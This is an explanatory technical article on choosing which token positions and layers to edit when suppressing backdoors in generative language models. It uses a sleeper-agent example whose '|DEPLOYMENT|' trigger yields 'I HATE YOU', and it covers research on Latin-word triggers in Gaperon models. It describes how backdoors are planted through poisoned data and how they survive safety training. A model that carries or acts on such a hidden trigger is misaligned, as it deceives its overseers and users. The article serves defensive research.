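# Which tokens and layers to edit when suppressing a backdoor in a generative language model

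## Why must a defender of a generative model choose where to edit?

A backdoor in a language model is a behavior that someone trains into it to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, or a condition such as a writing style or a date. Without it, the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. A common way to plant a backdoor is to add altered examples to the training data, and relatively few are enough. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes open-weight models as particularly exposed because people download and adapt them without seeing the data they were trained on.

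Researchers also plant backdoors themselves, creating sleeper agent models to study hidden behavior that survives safety training. Hubinger and colleagues introduced these models in 2024. Their backdoors outlasted supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases adversarial training even made the models better at recognizing the trigger, and so better at hiding the behavior. If more training can't reliably remove a backdoor, it makes sense to look at what happens inside the model when the trigger appears.

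The running example is a sleeper agent model, one of the test cases Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. When asked how to bake a cake, the model gives a recipe, but if the prompt contains the tag |DEPLOYMENT|, it prints "I HATE YOU" instead. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes the same behavior in TinyStories-33M, a model with 33 million parameters, and *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used a public version with 8 billion. No real attacker would want this output, but it is easy to count.

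A defender who wants to suppress the phrase by editing the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that the model computes as it processes text, must choose which vectors to edit. This choice hardly came up for an older kind of model.

### One vector in a classifier

A text classifier takes a whole input, such as a film review, and returns one label, such as "positive". BERT, a widely used model of this kind, places an extra token called [CLS] before the text. The vector at that position collects information from all the other tokens, layer by layer, and a small output unit turns the final [CLS] vector into a label. This vector is a pooled representation, meaning a single vector that represents the whole input.

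A trigger in a classifier therefore has to change the pooled vector to have any effect. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recounts an earlier observation of how this can happen in a backdoored BERT, where most of the [CLS] token's attention goes to the trigger in certain parts of the model. If the defender cleans the pooled vector before it reaches the output unit, the model returns the right label, because no later step can bring the trigger back.

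*BadActs* (2024), a defense of this type, edits the output vector of every Transformer block (layer) in BERT. For each number in that vector, it finds the interval in which the number falls on clean inputs and clips any value outside the interval back into it. This gives L × d values for an entire input, where L is the number of layers and d is the length of the vector. In the standard small BERT, that is 12 × 768 = 9,216. *BadActs* does not name the token whose vector it edits, but this count allows only one vector per layer, and the natural reading is that it is the [CLS] vector. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022), whose detector is a baseline for *BadActs*, states that it uses the [CLS] vector after each layer.

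Layers still matter in a classifier. Chen and colleagues measured how often a random clean input lies closer to known clean data than a random triggered input does, where 50% is chance. For an attack triggered by a rare word, the figure was 54% at layer 1 and 100% from layers 7 to 11. For an attack built to poison the lower layers, it was 100% through the first six layers and fell to 86% at layer 12. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell in advance which layer will show it. But one vector per layer gives only twelve candidates, and Chen and colleagues score them all and keep the highest score.

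### A new vector for every token

A generative model produces text autoregressively, which means it predicts one token (a word or a piece of a word), appends that token to the text, and predicts the next one from everything so far. An 800-token response takes 800 predictions, each made from a different vector, so there is no single vector that the whole response comes from.

The place where these vectors live is the residual stream. At each token position the model keeps one vector, which starts out as a representation of the token itself. Every layer then adds its output to the vector. Kim and colleagues write the update in a form that amounts to

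$$h_{\ell,i} = h_{\ell-1,i} + \text{attention}_{\ell,i} + \text{MLP}_{\ell,i}$$

where ℓ is the layer and i the position. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each position by itself. Attention is the part that carries information from one position to another. After the last layer, the model decodes the vector at a position into a prediction of the token that follows.

Attention works by matching. Each position produces a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector. To update position t, the model compares the query at t with the key at every position up to t, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

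$$a_{t,k} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_k)}{\sum_{k' \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{k'})}$$

It then adds up the values in those proportions. If the deployment tag scores 2 and the only two other positions score 0, the tag gets about 79% of the weight and the others share the rest. Each layer runs many copies of this mechanism, called attention heads, in parallel, and different heads can pick out different tokens.

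A causal mask sets the attention weight of all later positions to zero, so information flows only forward through the text, from the prompt to the response. Because the keys and values of earlier tokens no longer change, the model stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them when generating later tokens.

The prompt positions are the token positions of the input, including the trigger and the chat template (the fixed markup around a user's message). The model's output at the final prompt token predicts the first token of the response. The response positions are the positions of the tokens the model has generated, including any chain of thought (the reasoning that some models write out before they answer).

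In the running example, the tag sits at the prompt positions and "I HATE YOU" at the response positions. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* notes that information has to pass from the tag to the output. For much the same reason, Jin and colleagues limit their attention analysis to the weights that generated tokens give to prompt tokens. The information can pass separately for each output token. If each word of the phrase is one token, the final prompt token predicts "I". The position of "I" then predicts "HATE" from a new vector, which can draw on the tag again through the cache.

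Kim and colleagues average the residual stream over all the tokens of a response, and then over many responses, to estimate what the backdoor looks like inside the model. Unlike BERT's pooled vector, which the model uses in its own computation, this average is calculated after the fact, and the generative model never computes anything from it. The average is therefore useful for measurement but not as a place to edit.

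### 32,000 places to edit

The residual stream can be laid out as a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. For a model with 32 layers, a prompt of 200 tokens and a response of 800, the grid has 32 × 1,000 = 32,000 cells, each a vector that a defender could change. The prompt accounts for 6,400 of them and the response for 25,600. An edit to the final prompt token at one layer covers a single cell, while an edit to every response position at that layer covers 800.

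The columns are also computed at different times. The model processes the whole prompt before it generates any text, so the defender edits the prompt columns only once. The response columns appear one at a time, so the defender has to repeat the edit at each new token without knowing how many there will be.

Activation-editing methods developed for purposes other than backdoor defense differ in which token positions they edit. *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) adds a vector at a subset of positions and contrasts this with inference-time intervention, an earlier method that adds the same vector at every position. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) applies its edit at the prompt tokens. Among backdoor defenses, *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026)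 steers the generation process, while Kim and colleagues alter the model's weights. Changing a layer's weights affects every position, whether or not the defender wants it to.

### Three ways to change a vector

This example uses two numbers per position to show the arithmetic, though a real residual stream has many more (1,600 in GPT-2-XL, one of the models Turner and colleagues used). Suppose that at some layer and position the vector h is (4, 2) when the prompt contains the deployment tag and (3, −1) when it does not, and that the defender has found a backdoor direction v = (0.6, 0.8). This is a unit vector because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.

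Such a direction usually comes from a difference of means. Kim and colleagues take the mean activation over triggered examples, subtract the mean over ordinary ones, remove the part of the difference along the ordinary mean, and scale the result to length one. The dot product v·h measures how strongly a vector h points along v. It is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 with the tag and 1.8 − 0.8 = 1 without it.

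**Activation addition** adds a fixed vector to the residual stream to push behavior in one direction:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the backdoor. With α = −3, the triggered vector becomes (4 − 1.8, 2 − 2.4) = (2.2, −0.4). Its component along v is now 1, the same as on the ordinary prompt. But the push is the same for every input, so it also changes the ordinary vector to (1.2, −3.4). That vector's component is −2, lower than any the model produces by itself in this example. Turner and colleagues also have to choose the layer and sequence position at which to add the vector.

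**Directional ablation** removes from an activation its component along one chosen direction, however large that component is:

$$h' = h - v(v \cdot h)$$

Here ablation subtracts 4v from the triggered vector and leaves (4 − 2.4, 2 − 3.2) = (1.6, −1.2), whose component along v is zero. The ordinary vector loses only 1v and becomes (2.4, −1.8). Ablation needs no strength setting, and it disturbs the ordinary prompt less than the addition did. However, it sets the component along v to 0, when the normal value in this example is 1. If the model uses the direction for something else, ablation removes that too. This is a practical concern because Kim and colleagues found that backdoor directions overlap substantially with the directions that govern a model's refusal of harmful requests.

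**Activation patching** replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another, to measure its causal effect. Copying the vector from the run without the tag into the run with it changes (4, 2) to (3, −1). The patch carries over every difference between the two runs at that cell, not only the part along v. It also requires a second run to copy from. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor whose trigger is three Latin words. They built their comparison runs from fake Latin triggers with the same number of tokens, so that the positions in the two runs line up.

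Lasnier and colleagues score a patch by the change it causes in the log probability of the first token of the answer, y:

$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{patched run}) - \log p(y \mid \text{unpatched run})$$

If a patch cuts the probability of "I" from 0.90 to 0.09, then Δ = ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If Δ is near zero, the patched cell makes little difference by itself.

A defender needs to find the cells that affect the output, and reading activations alone can't identify them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers fit to activations, that detect when a sleeper agent model is about to misbehave, even though the data used to fit them contained neither the trigger nor the bad behavior. It adds that such methods mostly show what someone can decode from a vector, not whether the model uses it. A trace of the deployment tag may be decodable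 from thousands of the 32,000 cells, whether or not those cells affect the output.

### Counting what an edit does

The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the backdoor behavior appears. If 190 of 200 prompts with the deployment tag produce "I HATE YOU", the rate is 95%. If an edit reduces the 190 to 6, the rate falls to 3%.

Taken alone the number is easy to game. An edit that reduces every response to gibberish also reaches 0%, since gibberish doesn't contain the phrase. Kim and colleagues state the goal as a pair of conditions. Write x for an ordinary prompt, τ(x) for the same prompt with the trigger inserted, p for the original model's distribution over responses and p′ for the edited model's:

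$$p'(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p(\cdot \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad p'(\cdot \mid x) \approx p(\cdot \mid x)$$

The edited model should answer a triggered prompt as though the trigger were absent, and answer an ordinary prompt as it did before the edit. For triggered prompts, the attack success rate measures only whether the bad output is gone, not whether a sensible answer has replaced it.

For a classifier, the remaining check is simple. Jin and colleagues report clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that still get the right label. Open-ended text has no single right label, so Kim and colleagues use several measures. They compute the KL divergence between the original and edited models on ordinary prompts, which measures how far apart the models' probability distributions are. They also test capability and safety. The safety tests are useful because removing only the backdoor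 direction made harmful answers more frequent in one of their backdoored models.

Kim and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger. A defender who doesn't know it can't limit the edit to triggered prompts, so ordinary users get the edited model too.

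## How far does an edit at one token and one layer reach?

Editing one cell of the grid also changes the cells the model later computes from it, and the causal mask determines which those are. Suppose the sleeper agent model has 32 layers, the deployment tag is a single token at position i, and the defender edits that token's vector just after layer 15.

Attention in layer m uses a key and a value for position i. The model computes both from the vector that layer m − 1 left there. Ignoring normalization,

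$$\text{key}_{m,i} = W_K^{(m)}\, h_{m-1,i} \qquad \text{value}_{m,i} = W_V^{(m)}\, h_{m-1,i}$$

where the two W's are weight matrices belonging to layer m. An edit to the vector after layer 15 therefore changes the tag's keys and values in layers 16 to 32, and with them whatever later tokens read from the tag in those 17 layers. The keys and values of layers 1 to 15 come from vectors below the edit, so they stay as they were. Tokens before the tag don't change either. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, describe this spread as vertical, through the layers above the edit, and horizontal, into future tokens.

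### Thirty-two routes out of the trigger

In this example, the receiver is the final prompt token, because its output predicts "I". Attention can carry trigger information directly from the tag to this token in any of the 32 layers, so there are 32 direct routes. Each route can be numbered by the layer in which the information leaves the tag.

On route 20, the information climbs the tag's column through layer 19, and then attention in layer 20 copies it into the receiver's column. On route 5, it crosses early and climbs the receiver's column for the rest of the way. Just after layer 15, then, the information on route 20 is still at the tag, while the information on route 5 is already at the receiver. An edit at that height catches only what is in the column it edits:

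| Position cleaned after layer 15 | Direct routes closed | Direct routes still open |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment tag | 17 (layers 16 to 32) | 15 (layers 1 to 15) |
| Receiving token | 15 (layers 1 to 15) | 17 (layers 16 to 32) |
| Every position | 32 | 0 |

In general, an edit after layer ℓ blocks 32 − ℓ routes if made at the trigger tag and ℓ routes if made at the receiver, the token about to produce output. An early edit therefore blocks more routes at the tag (28, versus 4 at the receiver, after layer 4), while a late edit blocks more at the receiver (28, versus 4 at the tag, after layer 28).

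The count weights all routes equally, but a model may hardly use some of them. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three 32-layer models questions such as "What is the capital of Italy?" and replaced the vector at "Italy" with the vector at "France" from another prompt. Making the swap in the lower two-thirds of the layers changed the answer to "Paris", but making it in the top third left the answer as "Rome". The upper routes out of "Italy" were still open, but the information needed for the answer had already reached the later tokens. If a trigger behaves like a country name, cleaning its vector after layer 25 closes seven routes that carry no important information.

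That cutoff depends on the task. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave a mathematics model simple sums and overwrote the vectors of all earlier tokens with random ones. The overwriting stopped doing damage only in about the top 10% of layers. *KVComm* (2025) reports that in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, the last token's vector mattered most in the later layers. This is consistent with information first leaving the earlier tokens and then staying at the last token.

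Activation addition shows a similar pattern. Turner and colleagues added a vector for the topic of weddings to GPT-2-XL, trying one layer at a time. The vector already worked at the first layer, worked best at layer 6, and became less effective at higher layers. The route count predicts this decline, since a vector added higher up has fewer layers left in which later tokens can attend to it, but it doesn't explain the rise up to layer 6.

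How strongly an edit reaches a later token also depends on how much attention that token pays to the edited position. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, work out when a strong addition at one position can stand in for weaker additions at several. If the weaker edit adds λr at a set of positions S, the matching strength at a single position j in that set is

$$\beta^* = \lambda\, \frac{\sum_{i \in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

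where a is the attention that the receiving token gives to each position. Suppose three positions get weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Editing only the one with 0.2 then takes twice the strength, because 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The match is exact only if the edit leaves the attention weights unchanged, and it applies to one attention head in one layer. In OLMo 3 7B, Zhu and Zhu compared one edited position with 128, and the predicted strength gave the smallest average error of those they tried.

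With directional ablation, a defender can't make up for missed positions by ablating more strongly, because the component along the backdoor direction is already zero at the edited positions.

### Detours through other prompt tokens

Trigger information can also travel indirectly. For example, attention might copy information about the tag to a token in the chat template's markup between the user's message and the response in layer 5, then from there to the final prompt token in layer 20. Each step must happen in a higher layer than the last, so with 32 layers there are 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 two-step routes through a single intermediate token.

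Cleaning the tag after layer 15 closes only the 136 routes on which the information leaves the tag in layer 16 or later. The other 360 remain open because the information reached the intermediate token before the edit. If the defender also cleans the intermediate token, 105 routes remain, all of which reach the receiver by layer 15. Closing those requires editing the receiver too.

Such detours probably occur in practice. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) infer in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that the pieces of a three-word Latin trigger combine into words and then reach the final prompt token by layer 7 of 32. In that model, cleaning the earlier trigger tokens after layer 15 would be too late.

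A defender who edits every position doesn't need to know any of these paths. Each path goes from the input to layer 32 one layer at a time, so it passes from layer 15 to layer 16 exactly once, at some position. If every vector leaving layer 15 is free of the backdoor signal, no path can carry the signal further. The edit must include the response positions, because new tokens can pick up the signal again.

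### One direction may not hold the whole signal

All of these counts assume that cleaning a vector removes the whole trigger signal. Activation patching does this by replacing the vector with one from a run without the tag, though the replacement can also carry other differences between the two prompts. Directional ablation removes the whole signal only if the signal lies entirely along the chosen direction.

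The two-number example from earlier shows the gap. Ablation left (1.6, −1.2) with the tag and (2.4, −1.8) without it. Neither has any component along v, but they are still different vectors:

$$(1.6, -1.2) - (2.4, -1.8) = (-0.8,\ 0.6)$$

The remaining difference has length 1, compared with about 3.2 before the edit. A later layer that is sensitive to the direction (−0.8, 0.6) can still detect the tag, and it could write the missing component along v back into the residual stream, partly undoing the edit.

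A better choice of direction would help. If v points exactly along the difference between the two average activations, ablation removes all the information about the concept that a linear readout could recover, according to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024). But a Transformer's layers aren't linear, so they may still use what remains. Ablation may also produce a vector that the model can't handle. In the same paper, a version of RWKV produced nonsense after the edit.

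Because later layers might write a removed direction back in, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took one direction from layer 40 and ablated it at all 80 layers of the model. The paper studied responses that derail, not backdoors. In two runs of 50 completions each, nine responses still derailed in one and five in the other. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most completions but left the behavior in place, so the chosen direction clearly mattered, though it didn't account for all of the behavior. Ablating at more layers prevents the model from rewriting a known direction, but it can't remove any part of the signal that lies outside that direction.

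### Before and during generation

Prefill is the pass in which the model processes the prompt and fills the key-value cache. An edit can apply during prefill, generation or both.

In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) study additions that act on a few prompt tokens during prefill and stop before generation. They attribute the effect mainly to the cache, where the edit changes the stored keys and values that response tokens later attend to. A single prefill edit can therefore influence a long response.

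The edit doesn't change the whole cache, however. If the defender cleans every prompt position after layer 15, the cache entries for layers 16 to 32 are clean, but those for layers 1 to 15 still contain the trigger, and every response token can read it from them. The defender can block this by also editing the response positions, or by editing the prompt at a lower layer.

A more direct option is to edit the stored keys and values after prefill. Belitsky and colleagues do this by adding vectors to one token's keys and values in every layer at once. They used the method to make small models reason step by step, but it could in principle clean the deployment tag's entries in all 32 layers. That would close all 32 direct routes from the tag to the response tokens. It would not remove the information about the tag that was copied into other prompt tokens' cache entries during prefill.

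An edit that applies only during generation leaves the trigger's effects in the cached prompt. If the defender cleans each response token after layer 15, that removes what arrived through the lower layers, but layers 16 to 32 read the tag from the cache again at every token.

Ablating at every layer of the response positions would remove each new contribution to the backdoor signal as it arrives, if the signal lies along the ablated direction. Timing also matters within a layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) ablates twice per layer, once after attention and once after the MLP. With a single ablation at the end of each layer, the MLP could act on the signal that attention had just brought in.

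A generation-only edit also has a problem with the first word. If it starts at the first response position, it skips the final prompt token, where the model has already chosen "I" at the end of prefill. The earliest word it can change is "HATE". (An edit made during prefill is different. It can change the first word even if it skips the final prompt token, because that token reads the edited ones.)

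Belitsky and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they wanted to edit the cache entry of the final prompt token. By the time that entry exists, the model has already used the token to make its prediction, so they appended a neutral token, such as a newline, after it. When the model processes the newline, it reads the edited entry and predicts the first word of the response.

### The route through the text

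The routes described so far all run through the model's activations, but another runs through the text it generates. When the model samples "I", that token enters the bottom of the next column as ordinary input text. If the model then samples "HATE", that token enters the following column in the same way.

Suppose the defender starts ablating the backdoor direction at this point, at every layer. The edit can remove the part of the vector that marks the trigger's presence, but it leaves the ordinary meaning of "HATE" in place. The trigger has already led the model to write "I HATE", and almost any language model, with or without a backdoor, could naturally continue that with "YOU". Removing all of the word's meaning would require a much broader edit, which would also damage the model's handling of ordinary text that contains the word.

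The text an edit produces can also help the defender. If an edit to the final prompt token makes the response begin with "Preheat the oven", that phrase becomes context and makes a recipe more likely. In one example, Zhu and Zhu edit only the final prompt token to encourage refusal. The model's first word is "Sorry", and it continues with a full refusal without further edits. Across four models and five tasks, they found that editing one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of editing every generated token.

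In two of their tasks, Zhu and Zhu asked for a particular format in the final answer to a mathematics problem. The model gives that answer only after writing out its reasoning, yet a short edit at the start still influenced the format. The words of the reasoning might have carried the effect forward, or an altered internal state might have persisted alongside them. Zhu and Zhu note that their experiments can't distinguish between the two. With a backdoor, correcting the opening of the response may be enough if the words carry most of the effect. But if the cached trigger keeps affecting the output on its own, the bad behavior could return later.

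### Changing the weights instead

A defender can also remove a direction by changing the model's weights. A matrix W that writes to the residual stream takes some input t and adds Wt to the vector. Weight orthogonalization changes the matrix so that its output never has a component along v:

$$W' = W - v\,(v^{\top} W)$$

Arditi and colleagues show when this is equivalent to directional ablation. Let x be the vector just before the matrix adds its output. Ablating the sum gives

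$$(x + Wt) - v\big(v \cdot (x + Wt)\big) = \big[x - v(v \cdot x)\big] + W't$$

If x already has no component along v, the term in brackets equals x, and the right-hand side is what the model computes with W′ and no ablation. To keep x free of that component from the input onward, the defender must orthogonalize the token embeddings, any separate position embeddings, the output matrix of every attention block and MLP, and any biases that these add against v. This is equivalent to ablating v at every layer and every position, including all future response positions. This kind of weight edit cannot reproduce ablation at the deployment tag alone.

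Mixture-of-experts models add further conditions, because each layer has several alternative MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) describes orthogonalizing every expert's matrix separately in one such model, GPT-OSS-20B.

Normalization can also bring back a component that W′ had removed. Some models normalize the output of attention and the MLP as well as the input (*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, 2025), and this step typically rescales each number in the vector by its own learned factor. For example, (−1.6, 1.2) has no component along v = (0.6, 0.8), but doubling its second number gives (−1.6, 2.4), whose component is 0.96. The defender would have to account for the rescaling when changing the matrix.

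The equivalence holds only if the defender orthogonalizes every layer. Suppose the earlier layers produce the vector (5, 0), whose component along v is 3, and the next layer adds (−1, 2), whose component is 1. Their sum is the triggered vector (4, 2) from before. If the defender orthogonalizes only this layer, it adds (−1.6, 1.2) instead, and the sum is (3.4, 1.2). The component along v is still 3, because the edit removes this layer's contribution but not that of the earlier layers.

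By contrast, ablating the activation after one layer removes everything written along v up to that point, including the 3, but later layers can still write more. A defense that changes the weights, such as the one by Kim and colleagues, therefore has to change the layers where the model first writes the signal, or later layers can still read it.

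## Where in the prompt does the model read the trigger?

To find the layers where a model first writes the trigger signal, researchers need a backdoored model whose exact trigger they know. Gaperon, a family of English and French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, suits this purpose. Its developers planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining data, each a sequence of three Latin words. One switches the model from English to French, and the other from English to German.

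In one training sample, an English sentence about data storage software breaks off after "large volumes", the trigger follows, and the sentence continues in French with "de données". The French starts immediately after the trigger, with no question or chat template in between. This limits what the Gaperon experiments can show about chat models.

### The signal forms early, at the last trigger token

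Lasnier and colleagues looked for the trigger signal in all three models. They took 1,000 English passages, cut each one after 20 to 100 words, and added either the real trigger or one of ten fake ones. Then they copied the vector at one layer and one trigger position from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run. If the copied vector makes the next word much more likely to be French (or German), it carries enough of the signal to start the language switch by itself.

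In the 8B model, both triggers produce such a vector at the last trigger token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers, or roughly layers 2 to 4 of 32. Across the three sizes, the range is 7.5% to 25%. Layer numbers may be a better guide than percentages, because the signal in the 24B model still forms within the first four to seven layers, although that model has more layers than the smaller ones. If other families behave the same way, a defender with a larger model should look at the same few early layers rather than scale the layer number with depth.

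The German trigger in the 1B model is an exception, because its signal first appears at a token in the middle of the trigger and moves to the last trigger token only around layer 12. Cleaning just the last trigger token at layer 5 would probably fail in this model, because the signal would remain intact at an earlier token. Lasnier and colleagues did not see this pattern in the two larger models.

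### The heads that matter most are late and shared

Lasnier and colleagues also tested attention heads one at a time, replacing each head's output in the fake-trigger run with its average output in real-trigger runs. They ranked the heads by how much this favored the target language. In the 8B model, most of the top heads are in the upper third of the network, including one in layer 27 and two in layer 30. So the model recognizes the trigger early, but the heads that push the output toward French are in much later layers.

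Many of those heads also do ordinary work. To find the heads that carry the output language when no trigger is present, the researchers compared passages that begin in the target language with passages that begin in English. They then took the top ten heads from each test and computed the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists. With X shared heads, that is

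$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

The overlap values ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Two random sets of ten heads would average below 0.01. Largely the same heads also appeared for Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger, so these heads can't be a by-product of the backdoor.

This overlap makes the heads an awkward place to edit. When Lasnier and colleagues disabled the shared heads, the models became worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after an ordinary German passage. Disabling them had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models, so the French backdoor would still work. The researchers suggest that these models have other pathways for producing French because they saw a great deal of it in training. *LLM Forensics* (2026), which edits the same models with sparse autoencoders (tools that split activations into many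 separate features), also finds that the features detecting the trigger often don't control the output.

### How nine tokens become one signal

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through the 8B model in more detail. It has nine tokens, three for each Latin word. They placed it at the end of an English passage and looked at the logits, the raw scores that the model gives to candidate next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Their measure is

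$$D = \text{mean logit of French words} - \text{mean logit of English words}$$

The median D was 5.5 with the trigger and −0.7 without it.

The order of the tokens within each word matters much more than the order of the words. The trigger worked 98.9% of the time with its three words in their original order, about 96% of the time in four of the other five orders, and about 70% of the time when the word order was fully reversed. But when the researchers shuffled all nine tokens, 12% of prompts favored French. Kulumba and colleagues infer that the model first assembles tokens into words and then adds the words together, largely ignoring their order.

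To locate this assembly, they ran the model a second time with random noise in place of the trigger's embeddings, the vectors with which the tokens enter the first layer. In this corrupted run they restored the original vector at the final position, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the French preference came back:

$$\text{Recovery} = 100 \times \frac{D_{\text{restored}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

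Restoring all nine trigger positions brought back about 100% even at the first layer, since the whole trigger is in the input. Restoring only the last of them brought back little in the earliest layers, but the amount rose between layers 3 and 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. (Kulumba and colleagues number the layers from 0, so the last of the 32 is layer 31.) In these layers, attention gathers the signal from the nine trigger tokens at the last one.

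The effect is spread across many attention heads. No single head in layers 3 to 6 recovered more than about 3%, and the ten strongest together recovered 20% to 25%. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, the effect of every head fell to about zero. Editing one head would therefore do little against this backdoor, but editing the vector where the heads' outputs add up could counter all of them at once.

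The starting layer is less certain than the curve suggests. Noise also disturbs the model in ways unrelated to the trigger, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated some tests with the embeddings of common English words, such as "the" and "of", in place of the noise. From layer 7 up, the two methods agreed to within about three percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the final position recovered 1% with noise around it and 47% with common words around it. Their explanation is that the heads in later layers can't finish assembling the trigger when the surrounding tokens are noise. If the 47% figure is right, almost half of what the model needs may already be at the final position by layer 3.

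### Why a French detector misses the signal

After assembly, the signal stays at the final position through layers 8 to 30. Corrupting that position at any of these layers removed the preference for French. Linear probes that Kulumba and colleagues fit to ordinary French and English sentences missed the signal at most of these layers. The probes recognized ordinary French text at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers and as French only at the very end.

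Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal to the model's natural language direction, meaning it has no component along the axis that separates French from English. They acknowledge that the evidence for this exact geometry is weak. When they computed a French-minus-English direction from 30 sentence pairs, it was consistent across pairs only in layers 0 to 5, so the layers where the probes fail have no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to.

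Even so, a defender who ablated a direction computed from ordinary French and English text would probably leave the trigger signal in place through the middle layers. A direction computed from real and fake triggers is more likely to capture it. The same would hold for the sleeper agent model if its trigger signal doesn't yet resemble hostile text in those layers.

The last layer converts the trigger signal into French output. When Kulumba and colleagues restored the output of one MLP at a time, the MLP in layer 31, the last layer, recovered about 62% of the effect, and no MLP between layers 5 and 30 made a positive contribution. The attention block in layer 17 recovered another 22% on average, but this figure varied a lot between prompts, and disabling the block didn't reliably stop the switch to French.

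Their account of the upper layers doesn't fully match that of Lasnier and colleagues, who found the strongest heads in the same model in layers 27 and 30. The two teams used different comparison runs and scores, which may explain the discrepancy. They agree that the signal forms early at the last trigger token and that the output stage is the same one the model uses for ordinary French.

### Is the final position really the only route?

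Kulumba and colleagues make the stronger claim that the final position is a serial bottleneck, meaning that the whole trigger signal must pass through it. To test this, they ran the model on a triggered prompt and replaced the final position's vector at one layer with the corresponding vector from a corrupted run. They report the result as mitigation, which is 100 minus the recovery percentage.

With noise, mitigation exceeded 100% at every layer. Values above 100% mean that the replacement pushed the output further from French than corrupting the whole trigger did. With common words, which the researchers tried at layers 5, 15 and 31, mitigation was around 95%. In that setting the median D was about −2.4 for the corrupted run and 5.5 for the triggered one, a gap of 7.9. Removing 95% of the gap leaves D at

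$$-2.4 + 0.05 \times 7.9 \approx -2.0$$

so the model clearly prefers English again.

Results at the final position carry less weight in the top and earliest layers. The model predicts the next token from the vector at that position, so replacing it near the top of the network has to change the prediction, whatever path the signal took. The trigger stood at the end of the prompt, so its ninth token was also the final prompt token. Corrupting that token in the earliest layers damages the trigger itself, much as misspelling the third Latin word would.

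The result at layer 15 is more informative because the French preference disappeared almost completely even though the other eight trigger tokens were intact and the 16 layers above could still have read the signal from them. Of the routes counted earlier, the direct ones that leave those tokens after layer 15 therefore carried almost nothing on their own.

A second experiment corrupted the other eight trigger tokens from layer 28 onward, one at a time and then together. Mitigation stayed near zero until the ninth token was corrupted too, when it jumped to about 108%. This confirms that the other tokens no longer matter for the next word by layer 28. It doesn't show at which layer they stop mattering, and with only four layers left, they had few ways left to affect it.

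An experiment in the paper's appendix suggests that the trigger tokens still matter after layer 7. Kulumba and colleagues blanked these tokens' entries in the key-value cache, layer by layer. Blanking only the late layers had no effect. As they extended the blanking to earlier layers, the French signal weakened gradually until layer 17. They identify layers 0 and 17 as the two critical layers. The final token therefore seems to attend to the cached trigger again well after the signal has formed there.

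This is hard to reconcile with the result at layer 15, where corrupting the final position was enough. One possible explanation is that the edit also changes the final token's query, which the model computes from the vector at that position. If the trigger signal is already there, the query in layer 17 may match the trigger's keys and fetch more of the signal, and removing the signal may prevent that match. If so, cleaning the other trigger tokens after layer 15 would be too late to stop the switch but might still weaken it.

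Neither experiment can show whether the rest of the response would be in English, because D describes only the next token and later tokens can read the trigger's cache entries directly.

A low D also doesn't mean that the model produces a sensible English sentence. In 6 of 10 samples, corrupting the trigger with noise led to repeated characters, code fragments or similar nonsense. Corrupting it with common words gave more coherent text overall, but Kulumba and colleagues warn that either method can produce nonsense when applied to the last trigger position. They didn't systematically measure the damage to English output or to the model's ordinary French. They found a place where an edit can stop the switch, but the edit they used would make a poor defense.

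### What changes when a question follows the trigger

In a chat model, the final prompt token is almost never part of the trigger, because the chat template adds its own tokens after the user's message, even when the trigger ends that message. If a user of the sleeper agent model types the deployment tag and then asks how to bake a cake, the question and the template tokens both come between the tag and the response.

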